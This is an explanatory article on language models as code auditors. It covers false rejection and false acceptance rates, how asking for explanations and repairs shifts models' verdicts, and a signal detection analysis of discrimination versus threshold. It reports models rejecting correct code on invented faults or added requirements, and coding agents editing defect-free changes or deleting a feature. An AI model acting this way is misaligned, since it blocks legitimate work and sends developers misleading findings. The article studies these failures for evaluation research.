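# Asking Language Models to Explain Their Audits: Problems Found and Correct Work Rejected

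## Language models as auditors, and the two errors they make

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on the text before it. People use these models to write code, proofs and documents, and increasingly to check them. This has become common in code review, where someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it enters the product. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, conducted in July and August 2026. Of these, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

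An audit, as the word is used from here on, is a check in which a model reads a piece of work and says whether it meets a stated requirement or contains a defect. A small example is enough to show the parts. The requirement: given a non-empty list of positive whole numbers, return the largest number that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is no such number. The work:

```python
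def search(numbers):
    counts = {}
    for n in numbers:
        counts[n] = counts.get(n, 0) + 1
    for n in sorted(counts, reverse=True):
        if counts[n] >= n:
            return n
    return -1
```

For the list [3, 1, 2, 2] the function returns 2, because 3 occurs only once and 2 occurs twice. The auditor receives the requirement and the code, with no tests to run, and is asked whether the code meets the requirement. The auditor's decision to accept or reject the code is the verdict, and the right verdict for this function is to accept. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models the same question about more than 1,400 small programs.

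The function is lightly adapted from one in *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024), which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected, writing that the code did not account for how often each number occurs. An explanation like this is called a rationale, whether it comes before or after the verdict. The specific problem the model reports is called a finding. This finding is false, since the line `if counts[n] >= n` compares each number with its own frequency.

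### Three ways to ask

Someone setting up this audit could end the prompt (the text given to the model) in any of these ways:

- Does the code meet the requirement? Answer only yes or no.
- Does the code meet the requirement? Answer yes or no, then explain your answer.
- List what the requirement demands and check the code against each point. Then answer yes or no.

The top wording asks only for a verdict. The middle wording is verdict-first and asks for a verdict, then the reasons for it. The bottom wording is reason-first and asks for the reasons before the verdict. The reasoning that the model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

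The order matters because models generate text in sequence, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) makes this point about models that rate writing. If you cut off a verdict-first output after its first word, only a yes or no remains. But the request for an explanation is in the prompt, before the verdict, so it can still change the verdict.

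Asking for reasoning first also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning comes before the verdict. A prompt told GPT-3.5 to think step by step about the function above, but the model rejected the code in its first sentence. Tong and Zhang interpret the rest of the response as evidence made up to support that verdict.

### False rejection and false acceptance

An auditor can be wrong in two ways. It can reject the function above, which is correct, or it can accept a defective version, such as one that has `>` where `>=` belongs and so returns −1 instead of 2 for the list [3, 1, 2, 2].

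| | Auditor accepts | Auditor rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work is correct | right | false rejection |
| Work is defective | false acceptance | right |

Each error has its own rate, and the two rates have different denominators:

- false rejection rate = correct items rejected ÷ all correct items
- false acceptance rate = defective items accepted ÷ all defective items

The table scores only verdicts. If a model rejected the `>` version, claiming that the function never counts anything, its answer would still count as "right" even though its finding was false.

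Most papers call these errors false positives and false negatives, which can mislead readers because the meaning of each name depends on which outcome the researchers call "positive". Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their false negative is a false rejection and their false positive is a false acceptance. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) follows the same convention for a related task, in which models write a formal condition that a program's output must satisfy. Its false negative rate is the likelihood that such a condition flags a correct program.

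Other work treats the defect as the positive class, as a doctor does with a disease, so "positive" and "negative" swap in every term. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), a false positive is a warning about a security hole that does not exist. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), it is a review comment that flags a non-existent issue. In *SemGuard* (2025), it is acceptable code that a checker flags while another model is still writing it.

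The confusion can reverse the meaning of a result. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports 1,069 false negatives and 148 false positives from 14 models that had to say whether a program satisfied a given property. A false negative there means that a model answered "OKAY" about a property that the program violates, so in most of the errors the models passed bad programs. Under Jin and Chen's definitions, the same numbers would mean that the models mostly rejected good ones. The safest way to tell which definition a paper uses is to find one concrete case and check whether the code in it was good or bad. To avoid the problem, the sections below restate every source's results as "false rejections" and "false acceptances".

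Some measures cover only one of the two errors. An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), scored models by "requirement-conformance recognition rate", the share of correct programs that a model accepts, which equals 100% minus the false rejection rate. A model that accepted every program would score 100%, so their 2026 study paired each correct program with a defective one.

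### Why researchers expected explanation to help

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models eight solved word problems with the working written out, then gave them new ones. This raised the score of PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The paper gives two reasons for having models write out their steps that also apply to auditing. The model can break a problem into parts and spend more computation on the harder ones, and a reader gets some view of how the model may have reached its answer and where to look for a mistake. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was soon found to be enough to produce a chain of thought without solved examples.

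In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning after the answer instead of before it, and the gain on GSM8K vanished. Another Google model, LaMDA 137B, solved 6.5% of the problems with no reasoning, 14.3% with reasoning before the answer and 6.1% with reasoning after it. They also read samples of the reasoning. When the final answer to a maths problem was right, the steps were nearly always right too, which they attributed to the difficulty of guessing a number correctly. They warned that a model was much more likely to reach the right answer through wrong reasoning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a category that includes audit verdicts.

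Evaluation researchers quickly took up the idea. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate news summaries and chat replies, and compared its scores with human ones. On the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.34 when the model gave only a number, 0.56 when it gave the number and then explained it, and 0.64 when it analysed the text before rating. They advised always asking for an explanation or analysis, but could not say which order was better. The gain from explaining afterwards is odd, because the model had already given its score. Chiang and Lee guessed that a model which has to justify a rating tends to pick one that is easy to justify, and that ratings close to human ones are easier to justify. Their evidence comes from one model and two datasets. Rating prose also differs from searching for defects, and a correlation does not distinguish missed defects from rejections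 of correct work.

*CodeJudge* brought reason-first prompting to the question of whether code is correct. Tong and Zhang modelled their method on what they took a careful developer to do, and split the audit into two requests. In the first, the model identifies what the task requires, works through the logic of the code, and reports whether the code covers the requirements. The prompt forbids it to offer a corrected version. In the second, the model sees that report and turns it into a yes or a no. The comparison was a plain prompt that asked for yes or no at once. These are the accuracies for GPT-3.5, with no reference solution to lean on:

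| Benchmark | Plain yes/no prompt | Analyse, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval-X (introductory tasks, five languages) | 65.2% | 73.1% |
| APPS (competition problems) | 40.3% | 57.0% |
| BigCodeBench (practical tasks using many libraries) | 41.7% | 54.6% |

Analysis improved the results, including when the researchers supplied a reference solution. But 57% and 55% are close to chance, and on the competition problems, two smaller open models without a reference solution did no better with analysis than with the plain prompt. The way the prompt asked for reasoning also mattered. On HumanEval-X, a generic step-by-step prompt reached 68.6% in a run where the two-part method reached 74.4%. Under the generic prompt, GPT-3.5 sometimes repaired the code and could then judge the repaired version instead of the original.

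Tong and Zhang also read 600 of their method's mistakes. In just over half, the model had misread the code's logic, and in about a quarter it had misidentified the requirements. In the remaining fifth, it had complained that the code lacked error handling, such as checks for invalid input, which was often unnecessary. These complaints are an early sign of trouble because the model was faulting code for lacking things nobody had asked for.

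Later studies have strengthened the case for reasoning before a verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found an advantage of about ten percentage points for small models choosing the better of two answers, and *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were also better at judging code. These studies do not show what happens when the explanation follows the verdict. Jin and Chen cited *CodeJudge* to justify their explanation prompts, but those prompts asked for the verdict first, and they found that such prompts can raise false rejections. Accuracy may not reveal this increase because it combines both errors. It also cannot show whether a new prompt improved a model's discrimination (how well it tells defective work from correct work) or only moved its threshold (how much sign of a problem it needs before it rejects).

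### What each error costs

A false acceptance lets a defect through. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a new fault in how people view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after the change had gone in. This example concerns review in general, not a model's verdict, but it shows the sort of defect that reviewers can miss. Interviewees described changes that pass their tests and look right unless the reader knows the wider system. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they had encountered subtly incorrect code more often since AI began writing it, while 26% said less often.

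A false rejection creates unnecessary work. Someone has to read the finding, recheck the code and establish that nothing is wrong, or else "fix" code that was fine. An automated pipeline may have nobody to dispute the finding. In *SemGuard*, every false alarm makes the code-writing model discard what it has written and generate it again, which takes time and computing.

Wrongful rejections add up because most of the work an auditor sees may well be correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and that the auditor misses 20% of the defective changes and rejects 20% of the sound ones. It catches 40 defects and misses 10, but it also rejects 190 sound changes, so fewer than one in five of its rejections is justified.

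People facing such odds may stop reading. Jin and Chen warned in 2025 that frequent false rejections would overwhelm developers with misleading feedback and erode their trust. The evidence from practice is more mixed. Cynthia and colleagues collected 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers had left on open-source Python projects. Developers marked 71% of the threads as resolved, though a developer can close a thread without agreeing with the comment. Of the 15,652 threads that stayed open, only 1,056 drew any reply. Developers may not have read the other comments, or may have read them and seen no point in answering. Among 470 of the open discussions, the researchers found 67 in which developers rejected the suggestion as wrong and 112 in which the code was written that way on purpose.

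At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, developers were still paying attention to AI comments. Of about 1,200 who described how they respond to them, 89% said they check whether a comment is valid, 56% said they had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% said they mostly ignore them. For now, the problem there seems to be more the time spent checking comments than a loss of trust.

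How to weigh the two errors depends on the work. Jin and Chen suggest that a team that cannot accept a missed defect may choose a stricter prompt and tolerate the extra rejections, while a team that cares most about developers' time should keep false rejections low and avoid prompts that increase them.

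## What asking for explanations and repairs did to code review

In 2025 and again in 2026, Jin and Chen tested how asking models for explanations affects their code reviews. Both times they gave models a requirement and a short Python function, and varied what the models had to write in reply. Only the 2026 study included defective functions, so only it can show whether a prompt that makes a model reject more correct code also makes it catch more defective code.

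### The programs and the prompts

The tasks come from three public collections. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, MBPP has several hundred short and mostly basic ones, and QuixBugs has 40 well-known algorithms, each in a broken and a repaired version. For the 2026 study, Jin and Chen took broken HumanEval programs from an existing dataset. They created broken MBPP programs by joining the faulty opening of a program to the rest of its correct solution. The defects are small, such as a missing or extra step, or a wrong operator, variable or value.

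Each prompt contained the same requirement and code, and ended in one of these ways:

- Direct asks whether the code meets the requirement and allows only a yes or a no.
- Direct+Explain asks for a yes or no, then a brief account of why the code does or does not meet the requirement.
- Full asks for a yes or no, then an explanation, then corrected code.

Both of the longer prompts are verdict-first, so any effect they have on the verdict must come from the request itself.

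Full also differs from Direct+Explain in more than the repair. It tells the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, and asks for a yes or no answer. Only a model that answers no has to explain what is wrong, pointing to particular lines or conditions, and rewrite the function. Jin and Chen added the repair to see whether asking for a fix makes models more likely to find fault. Their design cannot separate that effect from the effect of requiring an explanation only for rejections. Full produced more rejections than Direct, whereas it would have produced fewer if the extra work had discouraged models from rejecting code.

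### Error rates under the three prompts

The 2025 study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2026 study kept the OpenAI and Google models, moved to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and added two smaller models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. These are the 2026 false rejection rates, in per cent, under Direct, then Direct+Explain, then Full:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
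| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 35.0 → 45.0 → 60.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 25.0 → 22.5 → 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 52.5 → 87.5 → 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 40.0 → 32.5 → 62.5 |

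Even in the Direct condition, which asked only for a yes or a no, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in every collection, and Llama rejected three quarters of those in MBPP. Asking for explanations made this over-rejection worse.

GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it rejected 43 correct programs under Direct and 120 under Full, while the number of defective programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. Its false acceptances there fell from 19 to 0 once the prompt asked for an explanation, and stayed close to zero under Full.

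When asked for a one-word answer, GPT-4o already caught 160 of the 164 defective HumanEval programs and about 96% of those in MBPP. With the longer prompts, it also caught the remaining four in HumanEval and the remaining 19 or so in MBPP, but it wrongly rejected 77 more correct programs in HumanEval and 267 more in MBPP.

Those numbers come from a test in which half the programs are defective. In the invented example, where 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, GPT-4o at its MBPP rates would catch about two more defects with Full than with Direct and reject nearly 500 more sound changes.

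Jin and Chen nevertheless see a benefit in the longer prompts. They write that greater prompt complexity can "elicit deeper auditing behavior", leading a model to raise more potential issues but also to make more false rejections. The error rates alone do not establish that the auditing is deeper, because a stricter threshold for acceptance would also reduce false acceptances.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet also became stricter, but much less so than GPT-4o. On HumanEval, its false acceptances fell from four programs to two to one as the prompt grew, while its false rejections rose from 43 to 56 to 59. On MBPP, asking for an explanation made it slightly more lenient, with fewer false rejections and a rise in false acceptances from 6.6% to 6.9%. Only the Full prompt made it stricter there.

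Asking for an explanation barely changed Gemini's results. Under Full, it rejected correct code somewhat more often in all three collections and accepted defective code somewhat less often, for instance 5.5% instead of 8.5% on HumanEval. Gemini accepted defective code more often than GPT-4o or Claude did, including 22.5% of the broken QuixBugs programs under both Direct and Direct+Explain.

Mistral, by contrast, became more lenient when asked to explain. Its false rejections fell in all three collections, by 13 points on MBPP, and its false acceptances on HumanEval rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. But under Full it was stricter than under Direct. Llama became far stricter when asked to explain, and its false acceptances on QuixBugs fell from 27.5% to 5%. Asking for a repair as well raised them to 30%, though Llama still rejected 77.5% of the correct programs. It made more errors of both kinds on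 QuixBugs under Full than under Direct.

Across the table, asking for an explanation raised false rejections in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, lowered them in 6 and left one unchanged. An explanation request alone therefore has no consistent effect. It made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, made Mistral more lenient and changed the others little. The Full prompt raised false rejections in all 15 combinations, so asking for one-sided reasons and a repair together is the more consistent cause.

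The 2025 results are similar. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 47.6% under Direct to 78.0% with an explanation and 89.0% under Full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 22.0% to 30.5% to 33.0%, and Gemini from 40.9% to 43.3% to 47.0%. On MBPP, Claude's rate fell from 43.1% to 33.9% when it had to explain itself, but the improvement disappeared under Full. Jin and Chen say the Full prompt made results worse by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, but only GPT-4o got that much worse, by 32 to 42 points. Neither of the other two models got worse by more than 11 points.

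### How well the numbers repeat

Both studies gave GPT-4o the HumanEval reference solutions under a prompt called Direct. It rejected 47.6% of them in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 study. On MBPP, the rejection rates were almost the same under the Direct prompt (36.3% and 35.9%) but differed under the Full prompt (69.1% and 87.9%). Jin and Chen note that companies update their models without changing the names and that small changes in wording can change a model's decisions. Either could explain the differences between the studies.

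The 2026 paper also reports results for the Full prompt twice, once in the main results and once as the baseline for an experiment that filters rejections by running the code. The two sets of figures should match, but they differ by up to 2.5 points for GPT-4o and by as much as 12.5 points for other models. The discrepancy matters most for Gemini, whose false rejection rates under Full are 34.1%, 39.6% and 32.5% in the main results but 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0% in the later ones. The later rates are all below Gemini's Direct rates, so the increase from Direct to Full in the main results may be noise.

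Llama's rebound on QuixBugs is just as unreliable. Its false acceptance rate under Full is 30% in the main results and 17.5% in the later ones, a difference of five programs out of 40. Claude's shift on HumanEval, by contrast, doubles in the later results because its false rejection rate under Full rises from 36.0% to 46.0%.

The increase under Full for GPT-4o, Claude, Llama and Mistral remains despite all of this, though it is only about three points for Claude on MBPP. No single percentage can be assumed to apply to another audit.

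### What the models said was wrong

Jin and Chen then looked at 4,190 false rejections for which a model had given a reason, and assigned each to one category according to the main complaint. Four categories cover 87.2% of them. To see what they mean, take an invented requirement: given a list of lower-case words, return how many of them have four or more letters. This invented function meets it:

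```python
def count_long(words):
    return sum(len(w) >= 4 for w in words)
```

For the list ["tree", "tree", "oak"] it returns 2. The findings below are also invented, one for each category:

| Category | Share of false rejections | Invented finding | Why the finding is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The function adds up word lengths instead of counting words." | It adds 1 for each long word. Adding their lengths would give 8. |
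| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function counts repeated words twice." | Nobody asked for repeated words to count once. |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "The comparison leaves out words of exactly four letters." | `>=` includes them. |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | "The function should return the long words, not a number." | The requirement asks how many there are. |

Running the function on the example list is enough to disprove the first and third of these findings. No amount of testing would disprove the other two, because the mistake is about what the requirement says.

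The remaining false rejections include complaints about extreme inputs that are not in the requirement, assumed input types, imagined crashes, rounding, slowness and untidy style. Complaints about speed, style and rounding are rare, so an instruction to ignore them would remove few false rejections. The Full prompt already had such an instruction for indentation and type hints. Most of these models' rejections of correct code were for supposedly wrong results.

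The same four complaints were the most common for all five models, though in different proportions. GPT-4o made 169 boundary claims, and Llama added requirements 217 times. Jin and Chen take this to mean that Llama is more prone to inventing constraints. But Llama also rejected more correct programs than any other model, so one would expect it to have a high count in any category. Gemini had the lowest counts and the fewest false rejections.

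The largest and least informative category contains rationales that claim in general terms that the algorithm is wrong or skips a step, often without an input that would show the failure. The models wrote all these reasons after their verdicts, so the categories describe how models defended a rejection, which may differ from what led to it.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of error in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They had eight older models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and some by models, and compared the verdicts with test results. They read 15 false rejections and 15 false acceptances from each model and worked out what had gone wrong.

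In a third of the false rejections, the model criticised statements that did not appear in the function or reported a requirement as missing when the code fulfilled it. In another 19%, it misinterpreted what a statement does. Less often, it objected to a call to code it could not see, or rejected correct code for problems such as inefficiency. In a few cases, the model was right to reject the function, which was faulty even though it had passed the tests.

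These categories do not correspond to those of Jin and Chen, who sorted rejections by what the model claimed. What they call a "logic error" could be either an invented statement or a misread one under these categories. But the two studies agree that most wrongful rejections rest on false statements about the code or the requirement, and that taste plays a small part.

Crupi and colleagues attributed 37% of false acceptances to faulty behaviour the model failed to notice, 32% to missing knowledge of the surrounding code and 27% to ambiguous requirements. Asking for an explanation might help with the unnoticed faults, but it cannot supply code the model has never seen or clarify ambiguous requirements.

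Crupi and colleagues also ran their audit with and without a request for a rationale, and the request made almost no difference. They scored GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.17 with a rationale and 0.16 without on Java, and 0.07 and 0.05 on Python. These results may still be consistent with the GPT-4o results, because an agreement score can stay level while false rejections rise and false acceptances fall. The paper gives those two error rates only for its best prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning.

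### Easy defects and doubtful labels

Under that best prompt, GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the faulty Java methods and 35% of the faulty Python functions. In Jin and Chen's tests, GPT-4o accepted between 2% and 11% of defective programs, even when it could answer with one word. The two studies used different models and different kinds of defects. Crupi and colleagues used errors that models had made themselves when writing code for tasks from real projects, while the defects in HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs are mostly small alterations to a working program.

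Another experiment by Crupi and colleagues suggests that such alterations are easy to spot. They used a tool to put a small bug into each of 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had both accepted. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. A model can therefore catch nearly every planted bug even if it misses half of the naturally faulty Java.

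If Direct already catches almost every planted defect, the code review experiments can provide little evidence that a longer prompt finds more. On subtler defects, asking for explanations could help more, or it could lead the model to reject more good code and still miss the defects. The 2026 study does not show which would happen.

Crupi and colleagues also rewrote each of the 332 functions without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or changing the type of loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, all of which it had accepted in their original form. Some false rejections evidently depend on how the code is written, regardless of what the prompt asks for.

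A second doubt is whether the labels are right. Jin and Chen count a rejection as false whenever the program is the collection's reference solution. They acknowledge that a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of the requirement, and that a model may have applied another. Labels in such collections are sometimes wrong. Crupi and colleagues checked the 460 problems they had planned to use and found that the reference solution failed its own tests in 59 cases, and that a function that did nothing useful passed the tests in 27 more. They dropped all of these problems.

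Doubtful labels could inflate every false rejection rate in the table above, perhaps most on MBPP, where the requirement is often a single sentence. They do not adequately explain the rise from one prompt to the next, because GPT-4o judged the same programs each time. At most, a prompt that encourages criticism may lead a model to object to an ambiguity it would otherwise have ignored. Jin and Chen similarly say that a request for explanations and fixes may signal a different standard of review, such as one that includes good practice.

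The study also tested only one wording of each prompt, and Jin and Chen say that several paraphrases of each would have made a stronger test. GPT-4o's effect is large enough that it would probably hold under different wording, but Claude's ten-point effect on HumanEval might not. The programs are short, self-contained Python functions, whereas a reviewer of a real change has to deal with a larger codebase, hidden dependencies and unwritten requirements. These give a model more chances to miss real problems and to report ones that don't exist.

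### Newer models

The newest model in either study dates from 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the prompt comparison on 2026 models. Three studies from 2026 come close, each in a different way.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, used a prompt much like Direct+Explain on definitions instead of code. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. They asked the model whether a definition was correct, and told it to answer true or false and explain its reasoning. "Reasoning" in the table below refers to models trained to work through a problem before they reply.

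| Model | Correct definitions rejected | False definitions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 83.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning | 77.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano without reasoning | 67.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 66.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 62.2% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 25.4% | 37.0% |

Five of the six models resemble GPT-4o under the longer prompts, accepting very few false definitions but rejecting a great many correct ones. Opus 4.6 rejected far fewer correct definitions but accepted more than a third of the false ones, often after pointing out what was missing. Ejaz and colleagues had expected the opposite, that models would accept nearly every correct definition and struggle with the subtly false ones.

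They also read 50 false rejections from each model. For every model except GPT-5.2 with reasoning, between 86% and 98% of the rationales rested on a misreading or an invented fault. In 62% of its cases, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a coherent criticism but applied too strict a standard. Definitions leave more room for such criticism than code does, because a careful reader can object to the wording of even an official definition, while a function either returns the right number or doesn't. The study shows that newer models still over-reject, but it can't show how much of this was due to the request for an explanation, because every prompt included that request.

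The other two studies asked for repairs. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) gave C++ programs from programming contests to two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B. They told the models to find and fix bugs, then repeatedly fed the result back in with no record of earlier rounds. Both models kept reporting bugs in programs that had none.

The amount of harm depended on the form of the repair. When Gemini could replace only one passage at a time, it broke the code in 29% of the rounds in which the code worked, in runs that began with a correct program. In runs that began with a faulty program, it repaired the code in only 2% of the rounds in which the code was broken. When it rewrote the whole file, these figures were 17% and 10%. Some runs ended with the model repeatedly making and undoing the same change.

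Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen that separates code the model confidently labels buggy from code it confidently labels sound. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped making edits, so every correct program stayed correct but no faulty one was repaired.

Wynter (2026) tested much more capable models on changes to well-known open-source projects in *Fixed or Deleted?*. Wynter told coding agents, which can read and edit files on their own, to review each change against the project's conventions and fix any problems it introduced. Five of the changes had no defects, and each model worked on each of them five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits to the code in 64% of these runs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 80% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. In its other five runs, Fable removed the feature the change was meant to add.

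Five changes are a small sample, the agents could not compile the code or run tests, and Wynter's company sells a checker that the paper compares with unaided review. A needless edit is also a milder error than a rejection if the code still works. But the instruction resembles what people give to coding agents, and Sonnet 5.5 edited the code every time even though the instruction left it free to report that nothing was wrong.

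## How to tell closer scrutiny from a stricter threshold

GPT-4o's results under the longer prompts could come from closer scrutiny or only from a stricter threshold. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested how well people hear faint sounds, because a listener who always reports a sound never misses one. They used signal detection theory to separate how well a person hears from how readily that person reports a sound.

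### Discrimination and threshold as numbers

Suppose an auditor gives each piece of work a suspicion score and rejects everything above a cut-off. Defective work tends to score higher than correct work, but the scores overlap because some correct work looks odd and some defective work looks fine. Lowering the cut-off catches more defects but also rejects more correct work. To miss fewer defects while also rejecting less correct work, the auditor has to get better at telling the two apart.

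The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores of each group follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same width. Two rates are then enough to work out how far apart the curves are and where the cut-off lies. Let H be the share of defective work that the auditor rejects (100% minus the false acceptance rate) and F the share of correct work that it rejects (the false rejection rate):

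- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It turns 2.3% into −2, 15.9% into −1, 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Discrimination, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for an auditor that cannot tell good work from bad. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. At c = 0 the auditor makes both errors at the same rate. The auditor is stricter when c is negative and more lenient when it is positive.

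The word "conservative" is best avoided here because it has two opposite meanings. Jin and Chen use it for a model that rejects more. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) points out that in signal detection theory it usually describes a high criterion, which in an audit means reluctance to report an error and therefore leniency towards the work.

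Here are four invented auditors, each judging a set in which half the items are defective:

| Auditor | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy | Items rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| Stricter | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2 | −1 | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| More lenient | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2 | +1 | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Better at telling them apart | 97.7% | 15.9% | 3 | −0.5 | 90.9% | 56.8% |

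The stricter auditor and the better one catch the same share of defects, so counting defects caught cannot distinguish them. Accuracy cannot distinguish the stricter auditor from the more lenient one, though the stricter one rejects more correct work and the more lenient one misses more defects.

The same thing happens with real models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a test of whether a model knows when to use an outside tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored almost the same, 0.65 and 0.64, although they made opposite mistakes. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

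A rise in the number of findings is no better as evidence of closer scrutiny. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code had security holes, and varied only the surrounding information, such as the code's supposed author. Alarming information made models report more holes, but it raised the shares of vulnerable and safe code they flagged by nearly equal amounts. Models often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual hole.

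Accuracy also depends on how common defects are in the test set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two AI judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable items, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, largely because most items are acceptable. A has the higher balanced accuracy, the average of H and 100% − F, by 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because it does not change with the share of violations. But it still changes when the threshold shifts, as the invented auditors show, so it cannot replace d′ and c for telling closer scrutiny from a stricter threshold.

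### GPT-4o and Claude on HumanEval

Jin and Chen do not report d′ or c, so the figures below are calculated from their error counts for HumanEval, which has 164 correct and 164 defective programs.

One obstacle is that z is infinite at 0% and 100%, and GPT-4o rejected every defective program under two of the prompts. The usual remedy, which Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, also use, is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Under Direct, GPT-4o rejected 160 defective programs and 43 correct ones:

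- H = 160.5 ÷ 165 = 97.3%, so z(H) = 1.92
- F = 43.5 ÷ 165 = 26.4%, so z(F) = −0.63
- d′ = 1.92 + 0.63 = 2.55
- c = −½ (1.92 − 0.63) = −0.65

The same steps give the other rows. The figure after each ± is a rough standard error, the amount by which an estimate is typically off by chance in a sample of this size.

| Model and prompt | Defective rejected | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
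| GPT-4o, Direct | 160 | 43 | 2.55 ± 0.23 | −0.65 ± 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, Direct+Explain | 164 | 96 | 2.53 ± 0.48 | −1.48 ± 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, Full | 164 | 120 | 2.13 ± 0.48 | −1.68 ± 0.24 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Direct | 160 | 43 | 2.55 ± 0.23 | −0.65 ± 0.11 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Direct+Explain | 162 | 56 | 2.57 ± 0.27 | −0.88 ± 0.13 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Full | 163 | 59 | 2.72 ± 0.32 | −1.00 ± 0.16 |

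The variance of z(H) is roughly H(1 − H) ÷ (nφ²), where n is the number of defective programs and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z(H). The same formula gives the variance of z(F), using F and the number of correct programs. The standard error of d′ is the square root of the sum of the two variances, and the standard error of c is half that. Discrimination is therefore harder to measure than the threshold. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's work, too, a change in d′ had to be twice as large as a change in c to be equally detectable.

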